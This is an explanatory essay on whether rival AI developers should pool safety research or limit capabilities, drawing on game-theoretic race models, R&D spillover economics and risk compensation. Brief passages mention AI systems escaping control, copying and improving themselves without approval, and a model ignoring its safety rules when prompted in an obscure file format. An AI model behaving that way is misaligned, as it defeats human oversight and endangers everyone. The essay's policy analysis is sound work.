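# International agreements on AI: sharing safety research or limiting capabilities

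## The two kinds of agreement and what developers want from them

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments increasingly treat that work as a source of national power. These developers, both companies and states, are rivals, but they share a danger because a system that escaped human control could do harm far beyond the organisation that built it. Rivals sometimes make agreements about a shared danger, and the proposals for AI are mostly of two kinds. Developers in a pooling agreement share their safety research or carry it out jointly. Developers in a restraint agreement limit how fast or how far they develop AI capabilities, up to a full pause.

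Agreements to share safety research and agreements to limit capabilities are both called "cooperation on AI safety", which makes them easy to confuse. A developer that agrees to share research gives away knowledge and goes on building, while one that agrees to limits may keep its knowledge to itself but has to build more slowly or stop. A developer could well want one agreement and refuse the other.

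### What each agreement asks for

Pooling has happened even between adversaries. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. They suggest that a state that finds a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval could likewise share it, provided that doing so reveals nothing sensitive. This would fit naturally into a pooling agreement. Friendlier governments have gone further, with the US and UK AI safety institutes running a joint exercise in safety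 research and testing.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a restraint clause under which two countries stop their own capability research and stop adopting techniques that would make their systems stronger. Their safety programmes continue, and neither country has to share its findings with the other.

Several other arrangements look similar but serve different purposes. Safety standards require developers to test and monitor their systems, but a developer that passes the tests can go as fast as it likes. Audits let an outsider check what a developer is doing, but the developer still sets its own speed, as under the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Benefit sharing divides the money from AI or access to AI. That may make coming second less harmful, but it doesn't share safety research or limit anyone's capabilities.

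A distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, helps to place all of these. Carlsmith compares the most powerful systems a developer has built so far (its "capability frontier") with the most powerful systems it could build safely (its "safety range"). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors bear on whether a developer manages it:

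- **Safety progress** extends the range.
- **Risk evaluation** means finding out where the range and the frontier lie, and forecasting where the next step will put them.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold the frontier back when the next step would leave the range.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of poisonous slime. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear. These stand for safety research, risk evaluation and restraint in developing capabilities. Agreements to pool safety research mostly help with the first, and audits mostly help with the second. Only a restraint agreement commits anyone to the third.

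### What a developer wants

Economists fold a developer's various aims into a single number, its payoff. For a country, Gan uses this one:

payoff = (chance of no catastrophe) × (value of surviving + share of control × value of control) − cost

"Control" is the strategic power that comes from having the stronger AI. In Gan's illustrative numbers, surviving adds 1 to a country's payoff and full control adds another 4. Two countries split control evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

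Companies want something slightly different. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models each company as having an ordinary business, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and a chance at a commercial prize that only one company wins. The prize is worth three times the ordinary business. When three companies are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so that chance makes up half of what each has at stake. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. By the same formula, a company one year behind two level rivals wins about 17 percent of the time.

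*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the profits companies earn as they develop AI, which Gan's model leaves out. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by less, with its rival's, so two firms that advance side by side both earn more. Restraint therefore means giving up profit growth even when everyone keeps to the agreement, whereas the countries in Gan's model save money by pausing.

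### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Putting Gan's numbers for countries into the formula gives four outcomes. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by racing and only 2.5 by pausing too. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both race and get 1.0, when they could both have had 2.5 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells who each do better by betraying the other.

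Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. In the table above, mutual racing is the only one. Unless an agreement changes the numbers in the table, for example by making cheating likely to be caught, each country will sign it and then race.

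The payoffs in the table depend heavily on the value assigned to control, and Gan says that no evidence guides that figure. If the value is 2 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, mutual pausing and racing against a paused rival both yield 1.6, so neither country gains by cheating. A country whose rival races gets 0.6 by waiting and 0.4 by racing too, so it should wait. The dilemma therefore disappears if the two countries care less about beating each other.

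The game also depends on who suffers from a catastrophe. Losing control of a very capable AI system threatens a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself, so Roussel and colleagues call it a public cost. A factory fire, by contrast, hurts mainly the factory's owner and may even help its competitors.

Rivals can become more reckless when the harm from a catastrophe falls on everyone. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys every company's stake, but a company deciding whether to speed up counts only the possible loss of its own. With three evenly matched companies, each ignores two thirds of the total loss.

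But a public cost also gives each rival a selfish reason to hold back, provided the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when that reason outweighs the gain from accelerating. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear this cost, c. A country that keeps to the normal programme while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a rival on the normal programme therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation, before subtracting c. If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both countries keeping to the normal programme is an equilibrium, as is both accelerating, and their problem is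 closer to that of the friends choosing a coffee shop.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush. If it is not, rushing adds 40 points of extinction risk but gives you a better position if humanity survives. If extinction has zero value, and a world in which neither rushes is worth the average of one run by you and one run by your rival, then rushing is the better choice only if you value the rival's world at less than about a ninth of your own. Some governments may have a preference that strong.

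Neither argument shows that rivals will hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual acceleration stays an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country has accelerated, both incur c anyway, so the other gains nothing by holding back. This assumes that a second reckless developer adds no danger to the first. Gan instead assumes that the risk doubles from 20 to 40 percent when the second country joins. Carlsmith points out that if the second racer adds enough risk, going slow can be the only equilibrium. Carlsmith also grants that a government that does not believe in the risk at all will rush regardless and would see no point in an agreement.

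### Leaders, followers and states

Real developers differ in capability, unlike the identical sides considered so far, and the leader's reasons differ from the follower's. Roussel and colleagues model two states with different capabilities and find a range of cases in which the leader prefers to pause and the follower prefers to race. In these cases, the leader expects to win anyway and fears catastrophe more than defeat, while the follower sees the leader's caution as an opportunity. Both are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

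There is a little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they had fallen behind and less often when they were ahead. This result is tentative. The researchers had planned to test the effect of higher risk, and found no significant difference. The effect of being ahead is statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. The risk in the game also fell on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe from AI would not fall only on the developer that took the risk. There was stronger evidence that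 players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. A government also has a population to lose, which ought to make it more careful. But a state may fear that an adversary will dominate it if it comes second, whereas a company that comes second still has a business. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" leaves out too much, since a race could also end in defeat, in war, or with nobody in control. In the formula, Trump's view amounts to a very high value of control.

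### Which agreement first?

People who want rivals to start with shared safety research argue mainly that it is feasible. Bucknall and colleagues make the most careful case for this view. They look for research areas where even the US and China could cooperate without revealing secrets or speeding up each other's progress, and they find two good candidates: methods for verifying what a developer is doing, and shared protocols. Their paper examines the risks of such cooperation but doesn't settle how much it would improve safety.

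Others would limit capabilities first. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another non-profit, also want a global pause as the first step. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that knowledge alone will not slow a race. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and learning that a system is dangerous is of little use if nobody can stop its release. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If it doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next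 one replaces it.

Critics of a moratorium, such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reply that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a fair objection to one country stopping alone, but it is much weaker against an agreement that also binds China, unless China could cheat undetected.

A third group would do both. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants serious effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would nearly abandon technical safety work to pursue it. The main point of slowing down is to give safety research more time, so that research still has to be done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise list joint safety research alongside limits on development. The camps also overlap. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* and co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' paper. Restraint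 has support within the industry too, where the heads of several leading AI companies backed slower development in September 2026.

Still, diplomats have limited time and goodwill, and a developer has to decide what to offer first. That decision depends largely on two quantities. The first is safety spillover, the share of one developer's safety knowledge that also makes a rival's systems safer. If two bakeries share a wall, a fire in one could burn down both. When one baker discovers that flour dust can explode near a flame, her neighbor can use that knowledge too, but learning that her own oven's thermostat sticks helps only her. If most safety knowledge is like the discovery about flour dust, a developer lowers its own risk by giving its research away. A pooling agreement would prevent few accidents if most of that knowledge applied only to the developer's own systems.

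The second quantity is the speed of copying. When the first baker brings out a new loaf, her neighbour can buy one, taste it and sell something similar within the week, though imitation takes longer if the loaf depends on a starter culture in a locked cellar. In AI, the spread of techniques from the leader to others is called diffusion, and it happens through publication, imitation, theft and staff who change jobs. Fast diffusion shortens a lead, which makes it less valuable. It also makes pooling riskier for the leader when safety research has a capability externality, meaning a side effect that improves what systems can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both better behaved and a better product.

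Safety knowledge may not spread between countries as readily as capability does. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower at first gets most of its capability progress from the leader, but it develops safety knowledge on its own, at half the leader's rate. Gan assumed this ratio rather than measuring it.

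## When one developer's safety research protects another

When people say that AI safety "spills over" from one developer to another, they may mean that a developer's rival can learn from its research how to make safer systems, or that a developer's accident can hurt its rival. Safety spillover measures only how far knowledge carries over. Roussel and colleagues call the shared harm from accidents a public cost.

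### Shared knowledge and shared harm

The discovery that flour dust can explode is useful to two bakeries in different cities, even though a fire in one cannot reach the other. If the bakeries share a wall, a fire can spread between them, but their ovens may be so different that neither baker can learn anything from the other's repairs.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one company's model. If one chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, only the agency that runs it suffers, although the same safety training would help them all. By contrast, a system that escaped its developer's control could threaten every developer, even if the flaw was in a component that no rival used.

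Shared harm gives a developer a reason to want its rivals to be safer, but whether its research can make them safer depends on safety spillover. Formal models often include only shared harm or only spillover. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so harm is fully shared. But safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they have no research to pool.

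One developer's accident can also damage the reputation of the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged one American plant, but the public and regulatory backlash hit the whole industry. Plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up a body to inspect plants, do research and collect good practice. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, expects an AI disaster on that scale to hurt every developer.

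The timing of the nuclear reform is less encouraging. A 1975 change to American law had already given operators a good reason to cooperate by making every one of them help cover the losses from a major accident at any plant. They still created no effective body to police themselves until an accident happened.

One explanation is free riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that each developer benefits when others invest in safety and would prefer to leave the investment to them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) calls AI safety a public good, something people can benefit from without paying for it, and suggests an international Safety Project with its own computing power, engineers and access to models.

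Trout adds that exploratory safety research is expensive up front and that competitors can use much of what it finds, so developers probably do too little of it. The evidence for a shortfall is indirect. In a survey Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. They may well be right, but a developer could also neglect safety because it is in a hurry or doubts the danger. Free riding also doesn't affect all safety work equally. A company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would win customers, so developers already have a commercial reason to do that research.

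### What economists know about joint research

Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of when competitors should do research together. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives the classic model. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do to lower its cost per unit, then how much to produce. A share β of each firm's cost saving also reaches its rival for free. The firms always compete in the market, but they may choose their amounts of research separately or together.

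Firms that decide on research together do more of it than they would separately when β is above one half, and less when β is below one half. A firm's research lowers its rival's costs by β, but it lowers the firm's own costs by 1, which lets the firm take sales from the rival. In this model, a firm's sales depend twice as much on its own costs as on its competitor's, so the net effect on the rival is proportional to 2β − 1. If β is 0.8, research leaves the rival better off, and two firms deciding together will do more of it. If β is 0.2, much of the benefit to one firm comes at the other's expense, and they will agree to do less.

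In the model, sharing results and jointly choosing effort are separate matters, though people often confuse them in practice. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms that pool their results but choose their own spending make less technical progress than firms that do everything separately. In their main case, the combined benefit to customers and firms is greatest when the firms pool results and set their spending jointly.

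Goeree and Hinloopen (2005), in *Cooperation in the Classroom*, turned this model into a game for students. Two sellers each start with a cost of 25 per item, and spending x on research lowers that cost by the square root of x. If they share results, the spending of both counts for each. The theory predicts the following research spending per seller:

| | Each chooses alone | Both choose together |
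|---|---|---|
| **Results kept private** | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| **Results fully shared** | 1.8 | 9.2 |

If sellers share research but choose their spending separately, spending falls by about 90 percent, because each seller would be paying to lower its competitor's costs. If they also choose their spending together, each spends 9.2 and benefits from the total of 18.4, so costs fall as far as they would with private research, for half the money.

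Students in classes at the University of Amsterdam behaved less extremely than the theory predicts. Their average spending was 13.3 when they kept results private and chose separately, 6.9 when they had to share results, and 18.4 when they shared results and chose together. All three averages differed significantly from the theory, so its exact predictions deserve little trust, but sharing alone did reduce spending and joint decisions more than restored it. Unlike rival AI developers, the students also had an assistant to make their joint decisions binding. The assistant collected each pair's decision sheets while the two were still sitting together, so neither could cheat.

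### Which assumptions fail for safety

In these models, a rival's progress matters to a firm only because it makes the rival a stronger competitor. But if a rival's accident could ruin the firm, the firm gains when the rival becomes safer, even if the firm's research helps the rival very little. The threshold of one half comes from the way two firms divide a market, so it has no special meaning for safety research.

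For everyday errors, though, the market models may be about right. Tsoy studies mistakes that safety training can make rarer, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Companies that build products on a shared model invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because reducing errors lowers a company's costs and takes sales from its competitors. If they could set their safety spending together, they might well agree to spend less. The company that supplies the model may instead invest too little, because its safety training benefits every customer but its fees recover only part of that benefit.

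Shared safety research also protects a developer only if that developer uses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers were not willing to use what people already knew. A developer may also need the skill to use it. Kaiser (2000) models firms whose ability to absorb others' knowledge depends on their own research, and still finds that cooperation raises research effort when spillovers are large enough. This dependence limits free riding, because a developer that closed its safety team might not understand what its rivals published.

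The classic models also assume identical firms, but AI developers differ in how much they reveal. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, finds that a firm that leaks little prefers to stay out of an agreement to share results and plan research jointly if its rival leaks a lot. A secretive AI company with a rival that publishes freely is in much the same position, since it already gets the rival's research without an agreement.

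The value of having two research teams depends on whether they would discover different things. *The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures* (Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi, 2004) explains that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin assume finished knowledge passes between firms, while Kamien and colleagues assume research spending does. Suppose a lab's output is the square root of its budget. Two labs that spend 1 each and find different things have 2 units of knowledge between them, while a single lab that spends 2 has about 1.41. If the two labs make the same discoveries, they have only 1 unit between them, and the single lab does better. Nobody knows yet which approach to AI safety will work, so developers who pool their findings have a reason to keep separate teams.

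### A worked example

An example with invented numbers combines safety spillover and shared harm. Two developers each choose an amount of safety effort, s, at a cost of s²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Each developer's safety is its own effort plus a share b of its rival's, where b is the safety spillover, from 0 if nothing carries over to 1 if everything does.

Suppose any accident harms both developers equally, so a unit of safety is worth 1 to each of them, whichever one has it. An extra unit of effort is then worth 1 to a developer through its own safety and b through its rival's. The developer adds effort until the next unit would cost more than 1 + b, which happens at s = 1 + b. A developer choosing alone ignores the equal benefit to its rival. If the two choose together, they count both benefits, and each puts in 2(1 + b).

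Now suppose accidents harm only the developer that causes them. A developer choosing alone gains nothing from making its rival safer, so its effort stays at 1 whatever b is. If the developers choose jointly, effort is 1 + b. At b = 0 the two effort levels are equal, so an agreement has no benefit.

Suppose the developers also compete in the case where accidents harm both, so that each unit of safety that reaches the rival gives it a competitive gain of 2 at the expense of the developer that did the work. Separate effort falls from 1 + b to 1 − b. Joint effort stays at 2(1 + b), because one developer's competitive gain cancels out the other's loss. The table gives each developer's resulting level of safety.

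| Assumption | Effort chosen | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents harm both | separately | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| | jointly | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Accidents harm only their author | separately | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| | jointly | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Accidents harm both, and sharing helps the rival compete | separately | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| | jointly | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |

When accidents harm both developers and competition plays no part, increasing sharing from b = 0 to b = 1 raises each developer's safety from 1 to 4, even if they never discuss effort. When the competitive gain is included, the same increase lowers safety from 1 to 0, because neither developer will do research that helps its rival so much. Kamien and colleagues found this problem in ordinary markets. An agreement to exchange findings could therefore backfire unless it also commits developers to producing some.

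When b = 0, no knowledge passes between the developers, but joint effort still doubles safety if accidents harm both. Each developer has only promised to work harder on its own systems and doesn't have to show the other its research. This arrangement is closer to a safety standard than to a pooling agreement.

The agreement adds most when b is high, accidents harm both developers, and shared research helps the rival compete. In that case, it is worth 8 to each developer at b = 1 after subtracting the cost of effort, compared with 2 if sharing has no effect on competition and 0.5 at b = 0.

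The temptation to cheat grows at the same rate as the agreement's value. A developer that secretly returns to the level of effort it would choose on its own, while its rival keeps to the agreement, gains another 8, 2 or 0.5 in those same cases. The two gains match exactly because of the simple cost formula, but they are linked for a more general reason. The agreement is valuable because each developer, left alone, ignores how its work helps the other, and a developer that cheats goes back to ignoring this.

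A developer can gain even more by withholding results than by skimping on effort. In the case where the agreement is worth 8, each unit of safety a developer shares benefits it by 1, because its rival becomes less dangerous, but sets it back by 2 in competition. Its best way to cheat is to do one unit of research and keep the result to itself, which gains it 8.5. If the competitive loss from sharing were below 1, hiding results would make the developer worse off, and it would share them without any agreement. That fits the American decision to share permissive action links with the Soviet Union.

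The example overstates the benefits of pooling in some ways. It assumes developers keep the extra safety, but they might use it to justify going faster. It also counts only harm to the two developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may invest too little in preventing harms to other people, and two companies acting together can ignore those harms as easily as one can. The example also understates free riding, because it treats each unit of safety as equally valuable however much a developer already has. If each extra unit were worth less than the last, a developer whose rival worked harder would have a reason to do less.

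### Three kinds of safety work

The size of b depends partly on the kind of research. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) observed that generic research tends to spill over more than applied development. They also noted that an agreement can raise the spillover, up to β = 1 if the partners communicate perfectly and use everything they learn, for example in a shared laboratory.

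A general training method is the closest AI equivalent of generic research. If a developer finds a way to train models to follow instructions honestly, its rivals can probably use it on their own models, so b may be close to 1. Such a method may also make a better product, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep it secret. A pooling agreement could therefore add a great deal here, but it would be hard to keep. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing the safety findings while the members own the commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply. That might work where the safety findings can be separated from the commercial inventions, but a training method is often both.

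A test for dangerous abilities is easier to share. If one developer designs a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, a rival can run it on its own model, and passing the test does not make that model more useful to customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing as one way companies could cooperate, partly because outsiders notice things that a company's own staff miss. OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in 2025. Developers should often be willing to share tests without a formal agreement, except where, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, a test contains sensitive information about weapons. An agreement could still fund more and better tests. But a test protects nobody if the rival sees a bad result and releases the model anyway, so the effective b depends on how the rival responds.

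A fix specific to one model has a b close to 0. If engineers discover that a model ignores its safety rules when a user writes in an obscure file format, and they retrain it to stop, their work doesn't help a rival with a different model. Pooling such fixes would achieve very little. News of the failure can still be worth sharing, because other developers can then check their own models for it. Felstead also recommends that companies tell each other about incidents and near misses.

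## How safety gains are spent on speed

A driver with better brakes can either stop sooner or drive faster with the same stopping distance. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. AI developers could respond to better safety methods the same way. If they do, an agreement to pool safety research might leave the danger about where it was, even if everyone keeps to it. This is the strongest objection to sharing safety research without also limiting capabilities.

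The argument has four premises:

1. A shared safety method lowers the risk of building a system of a given capability.
2. Fear of that risk was one of the things holding developers back.
3. Extra capability helps a developer beat its rivals, so when the risk falls, each of them builds something more capable.
4. The extra capability adds as much risk as the method removed.

Few people would dispute that good safety research lowers the risk at a given level of capability, or that developers win races by building more capable systems. It is much less clear that fear of the risks holds developers back today, or that the risk added by moving faster would cancel the whole safety gain.

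### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this literature with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The teams also feel a certain enmity towards each other. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

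Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two fully hostile teams (an enmity of 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that is only slightly ahead knows it must keep safety low to stay ahead.

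Making safety easier to achieve reduces risk in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the range of capability as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If research halves the difficulty of making it fully safe, the range doubles, and the risk for two hostile teams who don't know their capabilities falls from 50 percent to zero. The teams cannot use the gain to build a more powerful system, because they are all building the same thing and differ only in how soon they finish.

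### When developers choose how far to go

Real developers also decide how powerful a system to build. A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four colleagues includes this choice in its safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that worked with Trager, turned the model into a web app.

The model starts with a curve that gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and will earn more if there is no disaster. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so the company could build the same system at lower risk. It could also build a more powerful one, and if it doesn't, a rival might. As the companies move along the new curve towards higher performance, the risk rises again, possibly to its old level.

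Companies stop raising performance at the performance boundary, where going further would be prohibitively expensive. After a small safety breakthrough, they may still be short of the boundary and can use the whole gain to raise performance. A large breakthrough takes them to the boundary with some of the gain left over, which lowers the risk. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so any breakthrough makes them safer.

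The essay *notes on risk compensation* uses a similar model with only one company. The company chooses a capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. Avoiding one is worth C + k to the company, where k is how much it prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, unless that is below zero or above the highest capability worth building. The table uses illustrative values of 1 for k and 3 for the highest capability.

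| Safety work | Capability a careful company chooses | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the company always builds at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 78% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 10% |

The careful company builds nothing until the technology is safe enough to be worth trying, so the first safety improvements add to the danger by leading it to start building. The essay compares this to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes overall. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly.

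Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that safety work would raise total risk, rather than just reduce it by less than it should. In the 2022 model, this happens only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, and the group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive". The essay takes the possibility more seriously where safety fears keep developers far below what they could otherwise build, but its author also expects greater speed to offset only part of the safety gain in most cases. Partial offset is therefore the safer assumption, and it weakens the case for pooling safety research but does not defeat it.

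A developer may not regard the offset as a loss. As safety work rises from 1 to 4 in the table, the careful company's expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.9, although a catastrophe becomes more likely than not. The company has chosen to use the improvement to gain capability. Rivals do worse because part of what each wants is an edge over the other. If both speed up equally, they face the added danger without gaining that edge.

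### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing over a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Extra power improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which is why a state might wait.

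A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces it by an amount between 0 and 1, which the authors call enmity. In one numerical case, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' behaviour changes when the risk from the most powerful version passes about 17 percent, and again at about 20 percent. The last column below follows from the paper's settings.

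| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait. If the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the follower waits. If the follower catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
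| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 11% |

In this example, research that cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent makes a disaster about four times as likely. Further research does reduce the chance of disaster, because by then the states have no more caution to give up. These jumps are so sharp partly because the states have only a few options. The general pattern is more robust, and still appears when there are more than two states, when disasters harm only the state responsible, and when no level of knowledge is completely safe.

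Making dangerous technology safer usually lowers the total risk when rival states are bitter enemies, because they will deploy it anyway. States that are less worried about losing are more cautious to begin with, and a safety insight has to be larger before it does more good than harm. But more enmity either raises the overall risk or leaves it unchanged.

Hostile rivals would benefit most reliably from pooling safety research, but they are probably the least willing to share it. Friendlier rivals could reach an agreement more easily, but they should worry more about what small advances will encourage them to do. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes holding back results until they are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or working on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose it instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries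 have avoided for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to field them while serious risks remain.

A follower that catches up can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on the level of enmity. When enmity is high and the follower has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology, it may risk deploying what it has. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the follower can get the same performance more safely. At lower enmity the follower prefers to wait, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

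### Charging for the acceleration

Cooperation can also bring deployment forward directly. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) models labs whose projects grow in value until each is worth deploying. The longer a lab does safety research before deploying, the more likely its system is to be safe. If two labs share computing power, data and discoveries about model design, both projects jump in value. The labs then deploy sooner and have less time for safety research, so the expected damage rises.

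In this model, the chance that a system is safe is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast the labs learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, five years of research give a 63 percent chance of a safe system and four years give 55 percent. A partnership that brought deployment forward from five years to four would raise the chance of an unsafe system from 37 to 45 percent.

Kapelko's remedy is a matchmaker that finds partners for labs and charges them a Pigouvian tax, a fee for the damage their acceleration is expected to cause. The matchmaker spends the money on research into keeping AI systems under control, which raises λ. Labs would join voluntarily because finding a partner and negotiating a deal on their own costs more than the fee. The scheme fails if too much of the research it pays for also improves capabilities, because each new deal would then speed up the race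 more than it improved safety.

The labs in this model pool inputs to capability, so the result does not show that pooling safety research is harmful. It applies to an agreement to pool safety research only to the extent that the research also advances capabilities. In these formulas, even research that does not advance capabilities leads to some risk compensation. When a safe outcome becomes more likely, a racing lab is willing to deploy at a lower project value, and therefore sooner.

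### Evidence from racing drivers and AI

Motor racing provides the clearest evidence of risk compensation. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, an American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. This offset only part of the safety gain. Drivers crashed more often but became less likely to be hurt, according to the NZ Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* The offset may have been complete in Formula One, where *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

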